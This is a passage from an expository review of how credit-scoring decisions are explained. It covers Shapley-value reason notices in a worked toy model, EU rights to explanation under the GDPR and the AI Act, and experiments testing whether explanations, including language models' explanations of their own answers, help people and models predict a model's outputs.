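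These shares add up to much more than the amount by which the lower-risk applicant missed approval. The approval threshold, a default probability of 25 percent, corresponds to log-odds of −1.10. The applicant's log-odds are −0.88, so they missed approval by 0.22. The procedure divides up a difference of 3.24, most of which lies between the threshold and a reference applicant with very low risk. A small reduction in inquiries might have been enough for approval, but the inquiries' share of 1.173 doesn't show how small.

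Nair and colleagues also trained the network so that six of the ten features could affect predicted risk in only one direction. More inquiries, for example, could never lower it. On held-out data this network was slightly better than an unconstrained one at ranking defaulters above non-defaulters (0.797 against 0.787, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). They think all credit models should have such constraints where experts expect a one-way relationship. This would also help applicants. If the lender guaranteed that a further correction would never turn an approval back into a refusal, our applicant could work out all 16 decisions, rather than 11, from the four pairs of corrections that lead to approval.

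### Which two reasons?

In the toy model, with the faultless applicant as the reference, the procedure gives Shapley values of 3 for D, 2.5 for I, and 2 each for H and U, so a two-reason notice names D and I. Shanklin and colleagues show that choosing the reasons with the largest values is the same as choosing the notice with the highest mean value. The table ranks all six possible two-reason notices by mean value and shows what happens if the applicant corrects both named faults.

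| Faults named | Mean Shapley value | Score after correcting both | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| D and I | 2.75 | 4 | Refusal |
| D and either H or U | 2.5 | 2.5 | Approval |
| I and either H or U | 2.25 | 3 | Approval |
| H and U | 2 | 5.5 | Refusal |

An applicant who made exactly the changes in the top-ranked notice would be refused again, while following any of the four notices in the middle of the ranking would have led to approval. The ranking's arithmetic is correct. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the ranking is equivalent to a test that replaces many groups of factors with their reference values. The test measures how closely the fall in the score tracks the share of the named factors that were replaced. D and I do best on this test across all the groups, but an applicant who acts on the notice makes only one particular set of changes.

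Shanklin and colleagues find considerations for and against dividing the 4 points between H and U. Doing so avoids double counting, but it keeps both faults out of the notice, even though correcting either one would lower the score the most. If the lender's record of the applicant's utilisation were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Correcting that error alone would not reverse our applicant's refusal, but correcting it and clearing the delinquency would.

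A lender could instead rank faults by how far the score falls when the applicant corrects each one alone. A two-reason notice would then list H and U, and correcting both would leave the score at 5.5.

Ranking faults by the effect of correcting each one alone can also miss the reasons entirely. If a lender adds the 4 points when either fault is present, and refuses an applicant who has both, correcting one fault leaves the points in place. Each fault therefore gets zero, and the lender has no reason to report. Shapley values still give each fault 2 points, which is a much better account of what caused the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues use this kind of case to argue that the educational purpose counts against the Shapley ranking but does not supply a rule to replace it.

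For our applicant, the lender could avoid the choice by naming all four faults, which is within the number that the CFPB considers helpful. This is rarely possible with a model that has dozens of features. The lender could also treat H and U as a single factor. That factor would get the full 4 points, and a two-reason notice would name it and D. An applicant who corrected everything in the notice would be approved, but would have corrected three faults when two were enough.

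However, Nair and colleagues group features by correlation rather than by interaction, and a short credit history and high utilisation need not be correlated. In their case study, the only notable interactions were between two measures of utilisation and between two measures of debt. The two measures in each pair were in the same factor, so the case study doesn't show how well the procedure works when features in different factors interact.

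### Choosing the comparison

The other major choice is the reference. Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly use an applicant with the best or nearly the best values on every feature, and suggest that percentiles such as the median would be more reasonable. They also consider the nearest point at which the lender would approve the applicant, allowing changes either to any feature or only to those the applicant can influence. This would show applicants the smallest changes they need for approval. But the position of the approval threshold is an estimate, and a lender might struggle to explain why it used different references for different customers.

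Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and one of the CFPB's examples uses applicants who narrowly passed. Such a reference also shows applicants where they fell short of what they needed for approval, rather than of a perfect application.

The toy model supports this argument. If the reference is an approved applicant whose only faults are H and D, with a score of 3, our applicant's Shapley values are 4 for U, 2.5 for I and 0 for H and D. The lender therefore names U and I, and correcting both leads to approval. The same happens with each of the four nearest approvals, because our applicant differs from each of them in exactly two faults. But each of the four leads to a different notice, and an applicant who receives one of these notices doesn't learn from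 it that correcting other pairs would also work, or that one correction isn't enough.

In October 2026, Sudjianto and Burakov examined what happens when a lender compares a refused applicant with real applicants who narrowly passed. One simulated applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The applicant's record and the model stayed the same, but the factor that contributed most to the difference in scores changed with the comparison group. It was the delinquency when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of those who narrowly passed, and revolving credit use when the comparison was with those who had more similar delinquency histories and were using 27 percent of their revolving credit on average.

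Both results are accurate, and the closer comparison may well be more useful to someone who cannot erase a delinquency. But letting lenders choose the comparison group can make notices less effective at deterring discrimination. A characteristic that the refused applicant shares with every comparison applicant gets a Shapley value of zero, so a lender that compared refused women only with approved women would never name sex as a reason. Regulators who want notices to expose discrimination therefore need to know how a lender picks its comparison group, as well as the reasons it gives.

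Sudjianto and Burakov also stress that their measure of how much an entry reveals about the risk of default, given the rest of the file, is not a reason for an adverse action. A lender that used this measure to choose reasons could leave out a delinquency that appears twice in the file, even if it was the main cause of the refusal. Regulation B forbids that omission.

Companies sell other tools for choosing reasons. Shanklin and colleagues note that the research organisation FinRegLab, working with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, tested such tools in 2023 using different criteria for judging the reasons. Which tool performs best can depend on the criterion. For example, the score falls by 7 points when the applicant corrects both faults in a notice naming D and U, compared with 5.5 points for a notice naming D and I, but the notice naming D and I ranks higher by mean Shapley value.

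### The right to an explanation in the EU

Article 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a company makes about them solely by automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A US lender, by contrast, must give reasons even if a person made the decision.

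The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrets protected the rest. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at her score. When she tried to enforce the ruling, a second court had to determine what the agency should disclose, and appointed an expert.

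The expert thought that CK needed at least the following:

- the personal data that the agency had used;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the formula gave her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The agency would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so she could check the information.

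Anyone who understood the formula could predict the score for any change in the data. They would need the intervals, because a raise that leaves an income in the same interval doesn't change the score. But this list wouldn't let an applicant predict decisions, because it doesn't include the threshold. The agency calculates the score, but the company that receives it may set the threshold. With only the toy model's formula, our applicant could calculate that correcting U and D would lower the score from 9.5 to 2.5, but wouldn't know that 2.5 was low enough.

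The CJEU ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. The Court did not require the company to disclose the formula. Neither an algorithm alone nor a detailed description of every step is a concise and intelligible explanation. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the standard as an explanation that enables the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision". If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

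The CJEU also held that, for profiling like that in CK's case, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed, and it addresses counterfactual anticipation more directly than anything in Regulation B. But it is only one way a company might meet the standard, and the judgment does not create a separate right to a counterfactual explanation.

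The Court did not specify which changes the company should describe, and this would matter a great deal for our applicant. Suppose the lender describes the effect of correcting each fault alone. If the "result" is the decision, the applicant gets four truthful answers, all refusals, and could easily conclude that nothing would help. If it is the score, they learn that the corrections would lower it by 4, 4, 3 and 2.5. Adding these numbers gives the right score for U and D together, but for H and U together it gives 1.5, well below the threshold, when the true score is 5.5. The lender could prevent this mistake by also reporting the effects of the six pairs of corrections. With those ten answers and the assurance that a further correction never makes the outcome worse, the applicant would know all 16 decisions. For a model with 20 yes-or-no features, the same approach would require 210 answers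 and might still miss changes that work only when three are made together.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including evaluating people's creditworthiness, as the industry association Leaseurope notes. Under Article 86, a person can ask whoever uses such a system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

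Article 86 covers decisions that a lender bases on the system's output, so it can apply when a loan officer makes the final decision and the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions do not apply. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The "main elements" of a decision resemble the principal reasons in a US notice, and the article does not require the lender to describe how changed data would alter the outcome. The lender must also explain the system's role, which might include whether the loan officer could override the score.

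An amending regulation of July 2026, known as the AI Omnibus, complicates the article's application date. It postponed the requirements for high-risk uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) of the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), the regulation did not change the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte specifies in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the postponed requirements are those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III.

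Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III. A lender could therefore argue that no credit model counts as high-risk until 2 December 2027, and that applicants cannot use the right before then. The Act also has a grace period for systems already on the market, so applicants whose lender uses an older model may have to wait longer. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, discusses the grace period in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

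## Experiments on whether explanations help people predict a model

The CJEU says an explanation should let a person understand an automated decision. Nobody can tell from the explanation's wording whether readers will understand the decision, but researchers can test this by asking them to predict what the model will do.

### How a simulation test works

Participants first see a model's inputs and outputs, and some also see explanations. In forward simulation, they then predict the model's outputs for new cases, such as other people's loan applications. In counterfactual simulation, they predict its outputs for altered versions of cases they have already seen, such as our applicant's file with the delinquency corrected. A model is simulatable to the extent that people can predict its outputs correctly in these tasks.

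Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed both tests in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* as cheaper substitutes for trying out explanations in real work, such as medical diagnosis. Their counterfactual test was harder than the version above. Participants saw an input, its output and an explanation, and had to say what change would produce a different output. A refused applicant faces the same problem, because no one gives the applicant a list of corrections to consider.

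People can do well on such tests without any explanation. Someone who assumed that the lender in the toy model refuses anyone with three or more faults would be right about 14 of the 16 possible applications. An explanation that left people at 14 would not have improved their accuracy. Experiments therefore need a comparison group that sees the same inputs and outputs but no explanations.

An explanation can also reveal the answer. Suppose participants have to predict the decision on our applicant's file and can see its Shapley values of 2, 2, 3 and 2.5. If they know the reference score is 0 and the threshold is 3.5, they can add up the values, get 9.5 and correctly predict a refusal, but they would have learned very little about how the lender treats other applicants. To prevent this, researchers can explain one set of cases and test people on another.

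### An early controlled experiment

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, were the first to use all these precautions in one experiment. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 of their predictions about the outputs of two neural networks. One network classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

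In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the model's output and an altered version of the input, and predicted the output for the altered version. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

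The researchers also made sure the model was wrong in half of the cases. Otherwise, a student who was good at judging film reviews could have predicted an accurate model's answers well without knowing anything about the model.

They compared five kinds of explanation, including LIME and Anchor from earlier sections. Decision Boundary shows the steps from the input to a nearby one with a different output, Prototype shows a similar example from the training data, and Composite combines the other four. The table shows the change in the percentage of correct predictions after students saw explanations. The first two columns of results divide the data by type of input, and the last two divide the same data by type of test.

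| Explanation | Film reviews | Personal records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7 | 70.7 | 69.7 | 63.1 |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results with asterisks were statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Twenty comparisons would produce about one such result even if no explanation helped. The confidence intervals were also wide, roughly 8 to 13 points either side of each estimate, so the experiment could easily have missed real benefits. Because no group repeated the test without explanations, some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same material twice.

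In one of the failures, the network classified a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary" and changing two other words made the output negative. Anchor explained the original output with the rule that reviews containing "bittersweet" are positive, which doesn't apply to a review without that word. LIME gave small weights to all three words that changed, so its explanation didn't suggest that changing them would matter. Students who had seen explanations made 13 predictions for this case, and only 7 were correct.

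The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". Their ratings did not predict their accuracy. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for personal records was almost the same.

### "Because" and "if only"

If knowing what caused an output doesn't tell people how that output would change, counterfactual explanations might help them predict a model better than causal ones. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested this with 127 people and a simulated app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used a standard formula with five inputs: units of alcohol, body weight, gender, how long the person had been drinking, and whether they had a full stomach.

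Participants first judged 40 cases. After each answer they learned the app's decision, in a form that depended on their group:

- Counterfactual: John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4.
- Causal: John is over the limit because he drank 4 units.
- Control: John is over the limit.

They then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations. The table gives each group's accuracy over both phases and its total ratings for satisfaction and trust.

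| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group, but the difference was fewer than two extra correct answers per 40. The causal group did not differ significantly from either of the others. The lack of a significant difference between the counterfactual and causal groups is surprising, because both sentences identify the number of drinks as the cause, but only the counterfactual one gives a number that would have put John under the limit. Counterfactual explanations may well have a small advantage over causal ones that an experiment of this size could not detect.

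People were clearly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, and trusted the app more. However, neither kind differed significantly from the control group's bare statements on these measures. The causal explanations may have scored badly because they added little to what people could already see in the table of inputs.

Warren and colleagues also found that people improved between the two phases only on questions about gender and stomach fullness, whichever explanations they received. These inputs each have two possible values, while weight and drinking time have dozens. Applicants may find it easier to learn how a lender treats a yes-or-no entry, such as a delinquency flag, than how it treats a percentage, such as utilisation.

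### Predicting the app and deciding for oneself

Psychologists at Trinity College Dublin followed this up with four experiments, each with 173 to 186 people. The experiments compared counterfactual with causal explanations, without a control group. Half the participants saw the alcohol app, and the other half saw an app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. The chemical app used the same cases but gave the inputs unfamiliar names, so that people could not rely on what they already knew.

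In the first experiment, participants rated how helpful explanations of the app's decisions were in 16 cases, then predicted its decisions in 16 others. They rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful, but predicted equally well with both kinds. Accuracy depended more on familiarity with the topic than on the kind of explanation. It was 66 percent for alcohol, the more familiar topic, and 56 percent for chemicals. Guessing would give 50 percent for either topic.

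In the second experiment, participants imagined that each new case described them, and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. The psychologists counted a decision as accurate if it matched the app's. The counterfactual group was more accurate overall, which suggests that counterfactual explanations can improve people's own decisions even when they don't improve predictions.

Compared with the causal group, the counterfactual group matched the app about 15 percentage points more often when the app's answer was that driving was safe, but about 8 points less often when its answer was that driving was unsafe. They were therefore more likely to judge driving safe in both situations. This raised their average accuracy because the cases were evenly divided between the two answers. The result is less encouraging than that average suggests, since driving over the limit is a much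 worse mistake than taking an unnecessary taxi.

In the last two experiments, the psychologists reversed all the app's decisions and explanations. For example, the app might now approve someone who had drunk heavily on an empty stomach. People predicting the alcohol app were now right only 42 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the chemical app. They still expected sensible decisions after seeing 16 strange ones. The 66 percent accuracy in the first experiment therefore probably owed a good deal to what people already knew about alcohol, rather than what they had learned about the app. The kind of explanation again made no difference to accuracy.

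### Explanations that change beliefs about the world

Counterfactual explanations can also lead people to conclusions that the explanations do not support. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise Tom, an imaginary friend who wants a higher salary. One group considered nine factors, including education, sleep, owning an office plant and renting a penthouse. A second group also learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group learned all this and also read counterfactual explanations, for example that the system would have predicted a salary of £30,000 or more if Tom had owned an office plant.

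Participants rated how well each factor predicted a high salary, and whether they would recommend that Tom change it to earn more. People who had seen the explanations gave stronger recommendations than those in the other two groups. But they rated the factors as no more predictive of salary than did people who had seen only the AI system's prediction. The explanations seem to have persuaded them that the factors cause higher salaries, which is a claim about the labour market, not the system.

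In a second experiment, with 271 people, Tešić and Hahn warned some participants that AI systems learn correlations and that a factor correlated with salary may not cause it. Among people who received explanations, the warning lowered recommendations to about the same level as among people who saw only the prediction. The explanations had a small effect in the first experiment. The researchers had also invented the system and its explanations, all of which presented the factor as an advantage.

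An applicant who learns that low utilisation would have led to approval could make the same mistake and conclude that lowering their utilisation would also make them less likely to default.

### Recent studies with people

Research from 2025 and 2026 gives further reasons to doubt that current explanations help people much in predicting a model. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicted house prices. They randomly assigned 236 people to see no explanations, feature importance scores, ordinary counterfactuals, or counterfactuals with a range of values for each feature. Participants first estimated the true prices of houses while they could see the model's predictions and any explanations. They then estimated both the true price and the model's prediction for new houses, without seeing any predictions or explanations.

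In the first part, people who saw ranges estimated true prices better than people without explanations. Röber and colleagues describe this as evidence of better understanding, but people could also have improved by staying closer to the predictions on their screens. The second part is the better test of whether people could anticipate the model, and none of the explanations made a significant difference to how well they did. The ranges did make people more willing to let the model decide for them.

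In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations need to be accurate to help people. They gave 200 people a task that they could not solve from everyday knowledge. Each case was a jagged line containing either a peak or a valley that determined its class. Random fluctuations of similar size made the peak or valley hard to find. A heatmap, like a feature attribution, highlighted part of the line. The heatmap also appeared in the test cases, but it did not give away the answer because it showed where to look but not whether the feature there was a peak or a valley.

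The highlighted area overlapped the true location by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 cases with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it. Average accuracy was 69 percent with full overlap and fell to 62.5, 54.4 and 52.5 percent as the overlap decreased. The difference between full and 85 percent overlap could have been due to chance, but accuracy was clearly worse at 70 and 55 percent than at full overlap.

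Even with perfect heatmaps, many people did little better than guessing. Of the 51 people who saw them, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 cases correctly. Only 12 of these 23 could say that the decisions depended on peaks and valleys, while nine named something else and two reported no pattern. Those 11 had also predicted well, so either they had the wrong idea of the rule or they could not put the right one into words.

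People's feeling that they understood the AI was again a poor guide to whether they did. In the groups with 70 and 55 percent overlap, where people did barely better than chance, 40 and 37 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. The study has no group without heatmaps, so it shows that inaccurate explanations are worse than accurate ones, but not whether they are worse than none. Baer and colleagues also used a rule they had written as the classifier, rather than a trained model.

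People also tend to infer answers to what-if questions from explanations that do not contain those answers. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of such misreadings, participants mostly understood importance scores correctly, as rankings. But four also took the sign and size of a feature's contribution as evidence of which way to change that feature. As with models A and B earlier, the attribution does not show which way to change it. Participants also assumed that patterns seen for one applicant would hold for others.

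The preference for counterfactual explanations is less consistent than the alcohol experiments suggest. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, participants understood counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), people's ratings of different kinds of explanation depended on the situation, and a counterfactual about the income needed for a loan was among the most popular. A lender therefore can't infer from satisfaction ratings which kind of explanation people generally like, let alone which kind helps them predict its decisions.

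### Language models in place of readers

Some companies and researchers now use language models to turn SHAP values into readable prose. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this prose is useful. The language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the prose and also took the place of human readers in all five experiments.

The model being explained predicted a household's weekly electricity use. Readers always had its inputs and, in the comparisons below, its SHAP values. The experiment tested whether adding a narrative helped them predict the model's output.

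| Task for the language models | Accuracy without narrative | Accuracy with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how wrong a forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, with a further group given narratives about the wrong week | 45.0% | 47.9% (wrong week: 45.8%) |
| Predict how the forecast would move if three inputs changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks, with or without narratives | 36.4% | 40.5% |
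| Recognise forecasts made from corrupted inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The researchers had corrupted the inputs by understating past winter consumption and overstating past summer consumption. The narratives faithfully described how the forecasting model used these numbers, and the language models that read them were half as likely to detect a problem.

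The third task is a counterfactual simulation test. Lukassen and colleagues call the first task forward simulation, but it is not a simulation test in the sense used here, because readers could already see the forecast and had to judge its error. The narratives' effect on confidence was less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. In the first experiment, the narratives did not significantly raise confidence beyond the level already reached with SHAP values and accuracy figures. In the second experiment, the language models reported more confidence with the correct narratives than with none, and narratives about the wrong week had a similar effect that narrowly missed statistical significance.

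It is uncertain how far the results of simulation tests on language models apply to human readers. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that language models can do well on these tests while making little use of the explanations. They had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, using test sets in which the classifier was wrong half of the time, so a reader who always gave the true answer would have scored 50 percent. On several datasets the language models scored above 70 percent without seeing any explanations or examples, because they made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations usually raised their scores only a little.

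Replacing category names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class 0" was supposed to force the language models to use the explanations. But the best results then came from a fake explanation that revealed which name belonged to which class and nothing about how the classifier worked.

A language model that predicts no better with an explanation may have ignored useful information, so the first four results for the narratives are weak evidence about what people would learn from them. This objection applies less to the result for corrupted inputs, because there the narratives clearly changed the answers. An experiment with people would be needed to show whether the narratives reassure them as much.

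### What prediction accuracy measures

The experiments with people used simple tasks, mostly for good reasons. Researchers need to know the right answers, and participants have to learn the task in under an hour. The small gains among participants who judged 40 alcohol cases with feedback are not promising for applicants, because an applicant who receives a single letter about a model with dozens of inputs gets far less practice. But applicants have much more reason to read carefully than people earning a few pounds for an online study.

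The simple tasks also don't test whether people can predict how corrections combine, which caused most of the trouble in the toy model. Each counterfactual explanation in the alcohol experiments changed one input, and that change was always enough to change the output. Participants never had to work out which pairs of corrections would succeed when neither correction would succeed alone.

Prediction tests can underestimate what people have learned. Hase and Bansal did not let students look back at the examples during the forward test, and some students said the examples were hard to remember. A student could have understood an explanation and then forgotten it. The tests can also overestimate learning, as when people use their own knowledge of drinking to predict the outputs of an alcohol app that behaves sensibly. Philosophical accounts of understanding differ on whether someone who predicts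 well but cannot state the rule has understood the model.

The choice of test cases matters at least as much. Suppose our applicant believes that the first lender uses the second lender's additive model. They would correctly predict 12 of the 16 possible decisions, or 75 percent, which is better than the average of any group in the alcohol and heatmap experiments. But their four mistakes would be on the four pairs of corrections that lead to approval. They would score well on a test with randomly drawn cases, but would get four of the six cases wrong on a test restricted to pairs of corrections.

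For this reason, accuracy is a fair measure of understanding only for the kinds of cases in the test, though it is still more informative than satisfaction, which had little or no connection with accuracy in several of these experiments. None of the experiments asked refused applicants to predict how their own lender would treat a changed application. A lender could test this fairly cheaply by giving some applicants its usual notice and others only the decision, asking both groups which corrections would lead to approval, then checking their answers against its model.

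## Language models that explain their own answers

The toy lender's model outputs only a score, so its explanations have to come from outside the model, but a language model can write its own. If a lender used one to assess applications, a refused applicant could ask it why and get a fluent reply. That reply is more output from the same model, though, and may not describe how the model reached its answer.

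*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to test such free-text replies by checking whether they let people predict the model's answers to other questions. In one example, someone asks GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answers yes and explains that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. Anyone who read this would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it gives the opposite answer.

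Chen and colleagues collected yes-or-no questions that a model's explanation seemed to settle, and asked people to predict the model's answers. With explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, people predicted correctly about 80 percent of the time. Whether an explanation led to correct predictions was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found it (about 0.02). The researchers therefore doubted that training models to win people's approval would make their explanations better guides to their answers.

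The 80 percent figure doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because nobody made predictions without them.

### Measuring the gain

Later studies ask an observer, either a person or another language model, to predict the answers to altered questions both with and without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

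normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

where A₀ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and A₁ is the share with it. A value of 1 means that the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means that it didn't help, and a negative value means that it misled the observers.

One item describes an employee and asks whether the person is likely to leave the company soon. GPT-5.2 answered yes, mainly because the employee had not been there long. In the altered version, the employee has more education and has been there longer. Five other language models, acting as observers, read GPT-5.2's explanation, and all five correctly predicted that it would answer no for the altered version. If two of the five had been right without the explanation, accuracy on this item would have risen from 0.4 to 1, and the normalised gain would be 0.6/0.6 = 1.

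The published scores are averages over thousands of items. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 72.5 to 82.05 percent, a normalised gain of 35 percent (9.55 of a possible 27.5 points).

### Gains across seven kinds of decision

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Six of their seven datasets contain records of people, from which the models had to predict heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employee departures, income or the result of a bank's marketing. The seventh contains moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of questions. For the six sets of records, the altered question used another real record that differed from the original in at most two features.

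Explanations helped observers predict the behaviour of all 18 models. The normalised gain ranged from 11 percent for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5 percent for Gemma 3 4B, also a small model. Larger Qwen 3 models gave more helpful explanations, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently each time. This explains only part of the shortfall, since an observer who always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 78 percent, while the gain with its explanations was 36 percent.

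The normalised gain also varied widely between tasks. It was 43 percent for diabetes but only 6 percent for the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions considerably worse. For about 6 to 15 percent of all items, depending on the model, every observer was wrong after reading the explanation. Some of these observers would have been wrong without it too.

In one dilemma, a car with failed brakes will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 let the car continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and it preferred not to take active measures. A reader would expect the same choice from that principle if the men and women were swapped, but when the researchers swapped them, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly here.

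### A model's own explanation and another's

Any sensible explanation might help an observer, even if it contains nothing specific to the model that wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family.

| Model family | Normalised gain with the model's own explanation | Normalised gain with another model's explanation |
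|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better for every family, and the differences were statistically significant. In the question about the employee, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also predicted that the person would leave, but its explanation emphasised low pay, a junior position, age and education. All the observers who read this explanation mispredicted GPT-5.2's answer to the altered question.

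But the other models' explanations still provided roughly nine tenths of the gain. One reason may be that explanations from any source make observers less likely to wrongly expect a change in the answer. In cases where the answer stayed the same, observers expected a change 17 to 39 percent of the time without explanations and 12 to 20 percent of the time with them.

Mayne and colleagues see the advantage of a model's own explanations as evidence that it has privileged knowledge of itself. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because the other models were explaining their own answers and had not learned from that model's answers. Another model given many of those answers might have done as well. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) made a comparison of this kind by training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's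 behaviour. When both were trained on the same data about one model, the other predicted that model's behaviour as accurately as the model itself did. The predictions were only yes or no, so a model could still have an advantage in explaining its own answers.

### Highlighted evidence and written reasoning

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared feature attributions with models' own explanations in the same test. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages, or said that the passage did not contain the answer. An attribution method altered parts of each passage to find which sentences and words most influenced the answer. The researchers inserted the top-ranked sentences and words into fixed phrases such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". GPT-5-mini then predicted the model's answer to another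 question about the same passage.

The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the percentage of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer, over 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
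| Most influential sentence and words | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Justification written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by GPT-4o mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

The most influential word may well have been a cause of the first answer, but it was useless for predicting the second. The most influential sentence was much more useful than the word, and more useful than the model's own justification. Making the attributions more fluent removed most of their usefulness.

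Step-by-step reasoning did best, but some of its advantage has little to do with how a particular model works. In one case, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer when asked when an "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded, but the model's reasoning on the first question had already noted that the passage did not mention that office. Llama's reasoning raised prediction accuracy by 24 points for Llama itself, but also by an average of 18 points for the other two models, so about three quarters of the gain was not specific to Llama.

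The advantage of step-by-step reasoning also depends on the task. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between reasoning written before an answer and a justification written after it. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' explanations to the user were more helpful than their full reasoning, which was over five times as long.

### People as observers

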